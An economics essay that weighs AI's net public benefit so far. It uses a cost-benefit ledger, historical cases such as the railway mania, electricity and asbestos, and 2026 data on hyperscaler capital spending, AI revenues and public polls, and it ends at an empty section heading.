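# Weighing the costs and benefits of AI during its rollout: what investment, public anxiety and productivity data can show

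## What it means for a new technology to have been worth it so far

Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer systems that do work which used to need human thought. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public attention has gone to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request. To judge whether a technology has done more good than harm, economists usually add up the gains to everyone affected, subtract the costs, and compare the result with what would have happened without the technology. The difference is the technology's net public benefit. This is hard to estimate even for a change that finished long ago, such as the electrification of factories, and harder for AI because people want the answer while the change is still under way.

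The facts people usually cite support different conclusions. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Investment is at a record. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) by four technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) forecasts as much as $828 billion from five companies over the year. Yet 64% of American adults think AI is developing too quickly, according to a September 2026 poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

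In a post of 15 August 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world." He was answering the charge that warnings from people like him had turned the public against AI, which he blamed instead on a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. In his view, an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer would not help, but curing cancer would. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine.

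In his concession, Amodei only compared what AI has done with what companies promised, and a technology can fall far short of its promises and still leave people better off. Wide use doesn't prove a benefit either, because a technology with a billion users can leave people worse off if the harm to others is large enough. Judging whether AI has been worth it so far requires deciding what counts as a gain, what counts as a loss, and by what date.

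### General-purpose technologies

Most economists who write about AI treat it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) takes these three criteria from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg and notes that most technologies meet each of them to some extent, which makes the label a matter of degree. In the paper's measurements, electricity spread more evenly across American industry than computers did, while computers improved faster and coincided with a larger surge in patents.

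Placing AI high on that scale is partly a forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three marks. Adoption is high and growing, companies are building related products such as coding assistants and new chips, and the models are improving rapidly. They also note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the case for wide spread rests more on the growth in adoption than on its current level.

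An early verdict on a technology of this kind is unreliable. If the product keeps improving, last year's evidence describes a worse version of it. If much of the value comes from later inventions, it will arrive late and in other industries. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) compares AI with electricity, whose largest benefits came from productivity gains across nearly every industry that used it. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of electricity to 1894, when the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up, and find that American productivity growth began to pick up only after 1915. They also think that electricity became worth its cost to a majority of households only after that year, once there were appliances to plug in. Someone assessing electricity in 1910 would therefore have reached a different verdict from someone assessing it in 1930.

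### The ledger

The sum that the rest of the discussion depends on has five terms:

Net public benefit = consumer surplus + producer surplus + external benefits − external costs − transition costs

*Consumer surplus* is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If a user would pay at most $30 for a month of a chatbot and the price is $20, her consumer surplus is $10. If the chatbot were free, it would be $30.

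*Producer surplus* is what sellers earn beyond the cost of the resources they use. If serving that user costs the company $12, including her share of the cost of building the system, its producer surplus is $8. The two surpluses add up to $18, the $30 of value minus the $12 of resources. The price determines how the two sides split this gain but doesn't affect its size. Workers sell their labour, so a fall in what they earn for the same work reduces their producer surplus.

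*External benefits and costs* are effects on people other than the buyer and seller that the price doesn't reflect. For example, a company that learns from a rival's published method receives an external benefit, while a family living beside a data centre's diesel generators bears an external cost.

*Transition costs* are what it takes to move from the old arrangement to the new one, including the months people spend out of work, retraining, and the expense of running two systems side by side. They are worth counting separately because they come early and mostly end, while the gains may last for decades.

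All five terms are measured against what would have happened without the technology, rather than against what came before it. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, and someone who simply compared the periods before and after AI's arrival would credit AI with the rise. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the increase predates generative AI. The same comparison could lead someone to blame AI for all of the later decline in a trade that was already shrinking, when only the decline beyond the existing trend is due to AI.

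Whether a technology has been worth it also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The British Treasury's guide to judging public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), defines social value as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, not just financial returns, but it counts only residents of the United Kingdom. A national government has reason to do that. When a technology is made in one country but has users and displaced workers in many others, counting only one country's residents can change the answer, so the definition used here includes everyone affected.

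A more basic objection is that some of these effects should not be added together at all. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that past certain critical thresholds a gain in one part of life cannot make up for a loss in another. Ruan also argues that an AI system may shape the very wants it then satisfies, which makes a user's willingness to pay weaker evidence of her welfare. Official practice has moved some way in this direction. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the Treasury now stresses that value for money is a balanced judgement with no single headline metric, and that risks, distribution and effects without a price all bear on it. These are good reasons to distrust a single total but weaker reasons to stop adding, since anyone who calls AI good or bad on balance has weighed its effects against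 each other somehow, and a ledger at least makes the weighing visible.

### Four distinctions

**Realised and expected benefit.** Realised benefit is what people have gained up to now, while expected benefit is the value of what they may gain later, reduced for the chance that it never comes and discounted for the wait. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 that is certain to arrive in ten years is worth about $61 today. Much of the argument over AI is between people who mean different kinds of benefit. Carollo and colleagues find small effects on jobs and productivity so far, but they think large and lasting productivity effects are likely and that most of the labour market transition is still ahead. Their findings and their forecast are consistent, but only the findings help show whether AI has been worth it so far, because that depends on realised benefit.

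**Resource costs and transfers.** A resource cost uses something up, such as electricity, an engineer's working week, or the months a laid-off clerk spends looking for a job. A transfer only moves money from one person to another. When a company cuts a freelancer's fee because software now does half of the job, the freelancer loses exactly what the company gains, and the total does not change. Taxes on AI companies are also transfers, and higher prices often are. AI companies' demand for memory chips has pushed up their price, as Carollo and colleagues document. On the chips that other customers still buy, the extra money is a transfer from those customers to chip makers. The resource cost is the additional chips that have to be made, and the phones and computers that nobody makes because the chips went to AI companies. People feel a transfer as keenly as any other loss, so the number of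 people who have lost money is a poor measure of the total cost.

The usual test of whether a change's total benefits exceed its total costs is named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do so. Defenders of the test argue that leaving losers uncompensated is acceptable because governments can redistribute through taxes, and because a person who loses from one change will probably gain from the next. The second argument is less convincing for a general-purpose technology, which may harm a person's current job and the job she would have moved to at the same time. Tibor Scitovsky also showed in 1941 that the test can approve a change and then approve its reversal, because what people would pay for something depends on how much money they have, which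 the change itself alters.

The main alternative is to weight each person's gains and losses before adding them up. An extra $1,000 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon, and a common formula expresses this as

weight = (reference income ÷ the person's income)^η

where η (eta) stands for how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With η at 0 every dollar counts the same and the result is the plain total. With η at 1, a person on a quarter of the reference income gets a weight of 4. Evidence on how people behave can inform the choice of η, but the choice is partly an ethical one, and two careful analysts can differ over it.

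The private return on a technology is what its investors get back, while the public return is the overall change in costs and benefits for society. Ruan describes the gap as one between capturing value and creating it. A company that uses AI to win customers from an equally good rival earns a private return, but the public gains close to nothing. A company that goes bankrupt after teaching an industry a better method may leave a large public return despite its investors' loss.

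### Productivity

Nobody can observe the total costs and benefits directly, so much of the debate turns to productivity, a word that refers to two measures. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. Growth in *total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it by subtracting the growth of capital and the growth of hours, each multiplied by its share of national income, from output growth.

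If output grows by 3% in a year and hours do not change, labour productivity grows by 3%. If the capital stock also grows by 6% and capital earns a third of national income, capital accounts for a third of 6%, or 2 points, of that growth, so total factor productivity grows by only 1%. The difference matters during an investment boom because a country that builds many data centres can raise its output per hour without getting much better at turning resources into goods.

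Neither figure measures net public benefit. A free chatbot adds little to measured output even if its users value it highly, and the harm done by a generator's fumes is not deducted from that output.

### An invented example

Suppose investors put $100 million into an AI service that drafts contracts for small businesses. The figures that follow are made up, in millions of dollars, and already discounted.

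In the first three years users pay 50 for drafting that is worth 110 more to them than what they would have had without the service, so they gain 60. They gain another 10 because the paralegals who still draft contracts by hand have had to cut their fees. The investors take in 50, spend 10 on running the service and have spent 100 on building it, so they are down 60. The paralegals lose the 10 in fees and another 20 through months without work and retraining. Noise and fumes from the data centre do 10 worth of harm to people living nearby, while other people gain 5 from free templates that the company publishes.

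Over the next seven years, construction is finished and the service is better. Users gain 110, of which 10 is again a transfer from paralegals, and the investors earn 30 more than their running costs. Bystanders lose another 5 on balance.

| | Users | Investors | Paralegals | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | +70 | −60 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| Years 4 to 10 | +110 | +30 | −10 | −5 | +125 |
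| All ten years | +180 | −30 | −40 | −10 | +100 |

At the end of year 3 the service has not been worth it. The losers are down 95 and the winners are up only 70, so it fails the compensation test. At the end of year 10 it passes easily, although the investors never get their money back and the paralegals are worse off than ever. The year 3 assessment was still correct for the costs and benefits up to that date.

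An optimist at year 3 could accept every number in the top row and still favour continuing. If the service had an even chance of surviving to earn the amount in the second row, the expected future benefit would be 62.5, which outweighs the 25 already lost. The optimist might also object to charging the whole building cost to the first three years. Spreading it evenly over ten years would put only 30 in this period and change the total from −25 to +45. This accounting is respectable, but it reintroduces the forecast, because the other 70 is an asset only if the later years are good enough to justify it.

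The weights can change whether the total is positive or negative at either date. If the paralegals earn a quarter of what everyone else in the example does, and η is 1, their loss over ten years counts as 160 instead of 40, and the ten-year total drops from +100 to −20. The total becomes negative once their weight exceeds 3.5. If the users are instead the poorer group, with two-thirds of everyone else's income, their gain in the first three years counts as 105, and the early total rises from −25 to +10. If the users compensated the paralegals in full, a high weight on the paralegals would no longer make the total negative, because they would have no loss to weight. Much of the disagreement over whether a technology was worth it can therefore be about whether anyone will actually make such payments.

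### What investment and anxiety would have to track

Investment would measure public value only if it rose when the total in the right-hand column was going to rise and fell when that total was going to fall. That would require investors to forecast well, sellers to capture a fairly steady share of what users gain, and the losses of workers and bystanders to reach investors as costs. Investment would also have to stay the same when the total was not going to change and only something else did, such as interest rates or the fear of falling behind a competitor. The example fails this test because investors who had foreseen their own loss of 30 would have invested nothing, and the public would have missed a gain of 100.

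For public anxiety to show whether AI has been worth it so far, it would have to grow when people had lost, or stood to lose, more than others gained, and ease when the balance improved. Survey respondents would need to know about effects on strangers as well as on themselves, which is a lot to expect. Their worry would also have to stay the same when only the news coverage or their opinion of large companies changed. If Amodei is right that the public's view of AI comes from a distrust decades older than the technology, polls would be negative whatever AI had done for people so far.

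## Historical cases: investment, fear and measured gains in earlier technologies

Steam, railways, electricity and computers have been in use for decades or centuries, so their histories can show how well investment and public fear predicted the outcome. In the argument over AI, optimists point out that electricity took decades to raise productivity, and sceptics point out that railways ruined many of their shareholders. The useful questions about each technology are how much people invested and what they got back, what the public feared, when gains appeared in the economic data, and who lost in the meantime.

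### Steam and mechanised textiles

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth up to 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, about 80 years after Watt's patent. From 1830 these figures include railways as well as stationary engines.

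Crafts counted both the growth in steam power per worker and the fall in its cost. To measure the effect of cheaper power, he multiplied the fall in the yearly cost of one horsepower by the number of horsepower in use. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the cost fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, and British firms had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910. The saving was about £38 million, or 1.84% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). Spread over 40 years, that is only 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The method leaves out gains that spilled over to other industries. Crafts argues that these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power.

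Steam's early contribution was small because steam was expensive. Steam power cost a Lancashire mill about as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, and water power remained cheaper for many firms. Costs fell quickly only after a better boiler in the early 1840s made high-pressure engines worthwhile in textile mills. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock, so anyone who judged technologies by investment would have considered steam minor.

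English textile workers feared new machines long before anyone could measure a gain from them. Between 1811 and 1816, bands of these workers, known as the Luddites, smashed the frames and looms that they blamed for falling pay. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) describe three recurring worries about technology. The one behind such attacks is that machines will replace labour on a large scale, causing unemployment and, at least for a time, more inequality. Another is a moral worry, which during the Industrial Revolution was that factory work would dehumanise workers. Mokyr and colleagues suggest that the greater fear today may be that losing work altogether will dehumanise people.

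In a later summary of this research, Mokyr and Vickers describe a record of rising living standards and largely failed predictions of calamity. That description is fair for the whole period up to the First World War, but it would have been little comfort to a handloom weaver in 1830. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen calls the wage stagnation "Engels' pause" because Friedrich Engels described its results in 1845, just as it was ending.

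Allen's explanation is that new technology raised the demand for capital, and so raised profits. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late 18th century to over 40% in the middle of the 19th, while labour's share fell from about 60% to around half. Owners invested part of their profits in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to keep pace with output. If this is right, taking money from profits to compensate the workers of 1820 would have slowed the investment that later raised wages. It also means that many of the workers whose wages lagged behind output died before that investment raised pay.

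Other economic historians dispute parts of this account. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures imply, though Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. Crafts (2020), in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, accepts that output per worker outpaced what workers could buy but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers bought, such as bread, rose in price relative to the things they made. Bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on grain all made food expensive, and mechanisation caused none of them. Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is not a case in which labour-saving technology badly cut labour's share. These accounts differ on the cause, but in both, most British workers saw little improvement for two generations.

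### The railway mania

British investors put far more money into railways than they had into steam engines. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites an estimate that railway construction took up 6.7% of GDP in 1847. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts that year's spending at about £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million. Nearly all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

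Most railway investors did badly. By April 1850 railway shares had fallen 66% from their 1845 peak, and between 1847 and the end of 1850 dividends fell from 7.0% to 2.7% of the capital invested. Fraud was common, but Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that the main problem was that lines cost more and earned less than promoters had promised. Promoters had promised costs of about £20,000 a mile and revenue of £2,000 a mile each year. Actual costs were 50% to 100% higher, and revenue on the new lines was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500. At the midpoints of those ranges, a line earned less than 4% of its cost each year, before running expenses, instead of the promised 10%.

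Railway managers may still have acted sensibly. Campbell and Turner compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would have preferred that nobody expand but could not risk standing still while its rivals built. Companies that expanded more earned better returns than those that did not. Much of the investment therefore reflected fear of competitors rather than confidence in demand.

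The most prominent warnings at the time were about money. *The Times* began a series of alarmed articles in July 1845, and *The Economist* followed in October. They were right that shareholders would do badly. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an engineering honour to the country but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures."

It is harder to say whether the public got a good deal. Odlyzko writes that the mania of the 1840s was a disaster for investors but left Britain with a very useful national network. Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Democratising Speculation*, call it a deeply inefficient way to build a network and much too wasteful to be considered useful. The two judgements rest on different comparisons. Britain was probably better off with its railways than with none, but may well have been worse off than with a centrally planned network like those in much of Europe.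 Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, quotes Quinn as saying that the poor layout has caused problems to this day.

Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that the rest went to others, mostly consumers. If that share is typical, shareholder returns reflect only a very small part of an innovation's total value.

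### Putting a number on the railways

Robert Fogel made the first serious attempt to measure what railways were worth to a whole economy. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel (1962) argued that if two services are close substitutes, the cheaper one can win nearly all the business while saving its customers very little. Historians had overlooked this when they inferred that railways were vital because they took most of the traffic from canals and rivers, and the same reasoning is still common.

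Fogel instead calculated the "social saving", which is the extra amount society would have had to pay to do the same things without the invention. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes it as

social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity used after the invention

Fogel applied it to the wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the Midwest to the American East and South in 1890. He compared the actual cost of these shipments with the cost of sending the same goods between the same cities by water, with wagons where no water route existed.

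| Extra cost without railways, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost in transit | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | 16 |
| Larger stocks of food | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
| Waterways built with tax money | 18 |
| **Total** | **70** |

The first figure is negative because freight rates per ton were lower by boat than by train, even over longer routes. The largest item is the cost of slow boats and winter ice, which closed the waterways for about five months. Fogel reasoned that eastern and southern cities could have coped by keeping an extra half-year's supply, worth about $297 million. Interest on that stock at 6% would have cost $18 million a year, and storage another $30 million.

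The total was about 0.6% of American national income, which was then $12 billion. Fogel later extended the method to other freight and, as Leunig reports, concluded that the saving from all freight was no more than 4.7% of national income. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed alternative. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the saving would have been more than a third of national income by Fogel's data.

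The method has errors in both directions. It overstates the gain by assuming that people would have bought just as much transport at the old price, when many trips were worth taking only once they were cheap. Leunig calculates that for English rail passengers in 1865 the social saving would be 4.5 times the actual consumer surplus. The method also understates the gain by leaving out what cheap transport did for other industries. A mail-order company such as Sears, whose 1897 catalogue indexed more than 7,000 kinds of goods, could lower its costs by operating on a scale that canals would not have supported.

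Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, tried to capture more of these effects. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties and used the results to estimate each county's access to markets. As railways spread between 1870 and 1890, farmland values rose by about 11% for every 10% improvement in market access. They also estimated that without any railways, farmland in 1890 would have lost 64% of its value. Fogel had proposed digging 5,000 miles of extra canals instead, but Donaldson and Hornbeck find that feasible new waterways would have made up only 13% of the loss.

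The 64% is a share of the value of farmland, which is a stock of wealth, while Fogel's 4.7% is a share of one year's income, so the two can't be compared directly. Converted into a yearly loss of income from land, the 64% would be a far smaller share of national income. Preliminary work on manufacturing suggests a larger revision. In *Railroads, Market Integration, and Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the American economy would have been 25% less productive without railways. In their account, factories that gained access to larger markets expanded, and the extra goods were worth more than they cost to make. Even with complete records and more than a century of hindsight, economists still disagree by a factor of about five on the value of a technology that was plainly useful.

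### Electricity and the factory

Crafts, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, estimates that the main boost to American growth from electricity came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. David attributes this delay to the way factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. When owners switched to electricity, they at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

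The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, stop one machine without stopping the rest, and arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft. This required new buildings and new habits, and owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still worked. IWB Blog, a site on innovation and technology, notes that companies took until the 1920s to work out how to restructure their plants. Economists have since named the resulting pattern in the statistics the productivity J-curve.

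The public mostly liked electricity. William Quinn, a historian of the railway mania, says in The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) that electricity, bicycles and motorcars all raised both fears and hopes. He can't remember a boom with as much active hostility as the one in AI. Many investors in electricity did well, but the collapse of Samuel Insull's American utility empire in 1932 wiped out the savings of hundreds of thousands of people.

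The Great Depression also brought the third kind of anxiety described in the history by Mokyr and colleagues. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen feared that growth was over because population growth and invention had run out. He was writing just after the decade in which electricity had transformed the factory, and not long before some of the fastest growth in American history. Experts could therefore misjudge a general-purpose technology even after its gains had begun to show.

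### Computers and the dot-com crash

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity grew by only 1.36% a year between 1974 and 1990, then by 1.54% a year in the early 1990s and 2.43% a year between 1996 and 2001.

Crafts uses estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to show how much of this came from computers, software and telecommunications equipment. Their contribution rose from 0.68 points a year up to 1990 to 1.79 points after 1995, and the increase of 1.11 points accounts for the whole acceleration. Even the earlier figure is well above anything steam achieved. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, had already described the contribution before 1995 as relatively large, and he later suggested that the real paradox was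 that people had expected so much. He thinks only a small part of the contrast with steam comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. He also warns that these calculations divide up the growth that occurred and do not establish how much slower growth would have been without computers, since some of the money would have gone into other useful equipment.

The best years for productivity overlapped with a stock market bubble. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Webvan and Pets.com failed, while Amazon survived and became one of the world's largest companies. Odlyzko identifies two especially expensive mistakes: the long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States and the European auctions of radio spectrum for third-generation mobile phones. Each cost on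 the order of 100 billion dollars or euros. The fibre used up labour and materials, whereas the auction payments mainly transferred money from shareholders to governments, although the losses look alike in company accounts. Productivity growth remained strong for several years after the crash.

Computers had also revived the old fear of job losses. In 1964 the American government set up a national commission on automation, after several years of predictions that machines would make much of the workforce redundant. Many typists and bookkeepers lost their occupations, but mass unemployment did not follow.

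### Cases that break the pattern

In all of these stories a useful technology eventually outlived its critics. Other technologies had no such happy ending.

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The additive was cheap and needed little investment. In 1924 several workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, some American cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales. A government committee then found no good reason for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and public concern faded for about four decades. Meanwhile cars spread lead through the air of nearly every city worldwide, harming the mental development of children who breathed it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

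Asbestos caused even less alarm. British factory inspectors reported its dangers in 1898, yet builders and shipyards kept using it for most of the next century because it was cheap and resisted fire. Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. Exposure at work still kills well over 100,000 people a year worldwide, often decades after they breathed in the dust.

Both harms were slow, invisible and hard to trace to their source, whereas weavers could see the looms that were displacing them. Public fear may therefore reflect sudden losses to identifiable groups reasonably well but often miss gradual damage to everyone.

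Heavy spending can also fail to produce much benefit. The British and French governments spent more than £1 billion developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and only 14 entered airline service. People had rightly feared its noise, and many countries refused to let it fly faster than sound over land, which helped to ruin its prospects. Governments paid for Concorde, so it is weak evidence about private investors, but cryptocurrency is a private example. Odlyzko says in The Star that few people still pretend it has any value beyond speculation, although its price has risen over the long term. Even if he underrates its uses, the price reflects what buyers hope to sell it for, and it can rise for years without much public benefit.

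### Selection bias

The usual analogies also suffer from selection bias, because people choose them from technologies that succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investors back 100 heavily promoted technologies and 20 turn out to be worth it. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 show no measurable gain in their first ten years, including 18 of the 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures. Of the 90 slow starters, 18 succeed, or 20%, which is the same rate as for all 100 technologies, so in this example a slow start doesn't change the odds of success. Someone who studies only the successes will find that 90% of them started slowly, and may conclude that AI's slow start is a good sign. The history of electricity shows that large gains can follow small early ones, but not that they are likely to.

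The choice of episode matters even within a single technology. Britain had three railway manias, and writers on AI usually cite the one in the 1840s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the 1830s mania was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. The 1860s mania was a disaster for investors, and Odlyzko told Harford that it is debatable whether the social gains outweighed the private losses.

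A similar bias affects the record of fear. Warnings about a technology that later flourished are easy to find and mock, but if a fear kept a technology from spreading, nobody can observe the harm it prevented. Fear also changes the technologies that do spread. Worry about exploding boilers and electrical fires led to inspections and wiring rules, and because these worked, the original worry now looks exaggerated.

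### How well the two signals did

The table sorts the main cases by the investment they attracted and by what happened to the main public fear about them. The words in brackets give the probable effect on net public benefit.

| | Fear proved mostly right | Fear proved mostly wrong | Little fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High investment** | Railways in the 1840s (gain); Concorde (loss) | Electricity (gain); computers (gain) | |
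| **Low investment** | Steam and textile machines up to 1840 (doubtful by then, gain later); leaded petrol (loss) | | Asbestos (loss) |

Investment appears to predict public benefit fairly well in this table, since three of the four expensive technologies benefited the public and two of the three cheap ones did not. Selection bias makes this much weaker evidence than it seems. Railways, electricity and computers are in the table because they became famous successes, and a fuller list of expensive projects would include many more that, like Concorde, did not benefit the public. Investment also did not predict when the gains would arrive or who would receive them.

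Fear was a worse guide to the overall balance of gains and losses. Even when fears proved right, the technology brought overall gains about as often as losses, and contemporaries could not have known which fears would prove right. Fears were more useful for predicting particular losses. Weavers lost their livelihoods, railway shareholders lost their money, and people under Concorde's flight path suffered from the noise. Public calm was the least reliable signal, because people stayed calm about asbestos for decades.

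## Investment, market prices and hype as evidence

The AI boom is still under way, unlike the railway mania and the dot-com boom, so the evidence about it comes from company accounts, forecasts and daily prices.

### Spending, debt and revenue in late 2026

Five American hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, do most of the spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, took the five companies' capital expenditure from company filings. The table adds the 2026 forecasts that Fitzgerald collected from four of the companies in October. Oracle's forecast comes from the earlier paper.

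| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| **Total** | **155** | **226** | **381** | **785–805** |

The companies define capital expenditure slightly differently, and the totals include some warehouses and offices. The 2025 total was about 1.2% of American GDP, and the forecasts for 2026 come to about 2.5%. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s, while railway construction reached 6.7% of British GDP in 1847.

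The hyperscalers used to pay for most of this out of their own cash. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warns that the hyperscalers' commitments are now outpacing both their earnings and their free cash flow, and that some have begun to borrow. Oracle is the extreme case, with capital expenditure for the year almost as large as its revenue of about $67 billion. In February it announced a $50 billion financing programme. Some obligations do not yet appear as spending. The value of leases Microsoft had signed but not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

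AI developers' revenue is growing fast from a much smaller base. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. Its operating loss was $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), which used up no resources. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

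Some of the industry's revenue comes from its own investors. In what the BIS calls circular financing, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying chips or computing power for several years. Such a deal can make sense for both sides, but it means the hyperscalers' spending and their sales are not independent signs of demand. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. Both have invested in AI developers that are also their cloud customers.

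Share prices peaked on 6 October 2026. By 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 10% below its record, and the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). Prices recovered a little the following week, then dropped again on 4 December after the news about OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, lost 7.8% that day. Market-wide falls of 10% are not that unusual (ABC News, *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, 2026).

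### The argument from investment

People who cite these sums as proof of AI's value usually leave out most of the steps. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Companies and their shareholders are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI.
2. They would do this only if they expected to make a profit.
3. Their expectations are about right.
4. A company makes a profit by providing something worth more than it costs to make.
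5. So AI is worth more to the public than it costs.

Investment in AI is a cost. The steel, chips and engineers' time that go into a data centre cannot go into anything else, and the benefit comes only when someone uses the result. GDP figures can obscure this because a new data centre counts as output even if nobody switches it on. The BIS cites estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. Those estimates measure how much people built, and they would be just as high if what they built turned out to be of little use.

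Companies may also invest without expecting the industry as a whole to profit. If managers think that only a few firms will survive, each may spend heavily to avoid being left out, as railway managers did in the 1840s. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will bring the winner $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each does best by spending $16 billion if the others do the same. Together they spend $80 billion, whereas two companies would have spent only $50 billion in total. If the market then turns out to be worth only $50 billion, the five lose $30 billion between them, even though each made a reasonable decision given what it knew.

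The BIS built a more detailed model of the same kind, with debt and investments between companies. In this model, the sector's surplus shrinks as spending rises, and can turn negative if AI is half as productive as companies expected and some of the financing falls through. The public would not necessarily lose as well, since competition between data centres also lowers prices for users. However, Wachter and Wachter note that cautious managers may invest too little, and that a company protecting a monopoly would hold back capacity.

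Profit often comes from providing something valuable, but investors will pay the same for a dollar of future profit if it comes from customers taken from an equally good rival or from wages that clients no longer have to pay. The BIS documents that a growing share of companies tell investors in earnings calls that they plan to automate work and replace labour. To the extent that share prices reflect these plans, they reflect a transfer from workers as well as a gain in efficiency. Profits were also high while wages stagnated during Engels' pause.

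### How much of the value investors keep

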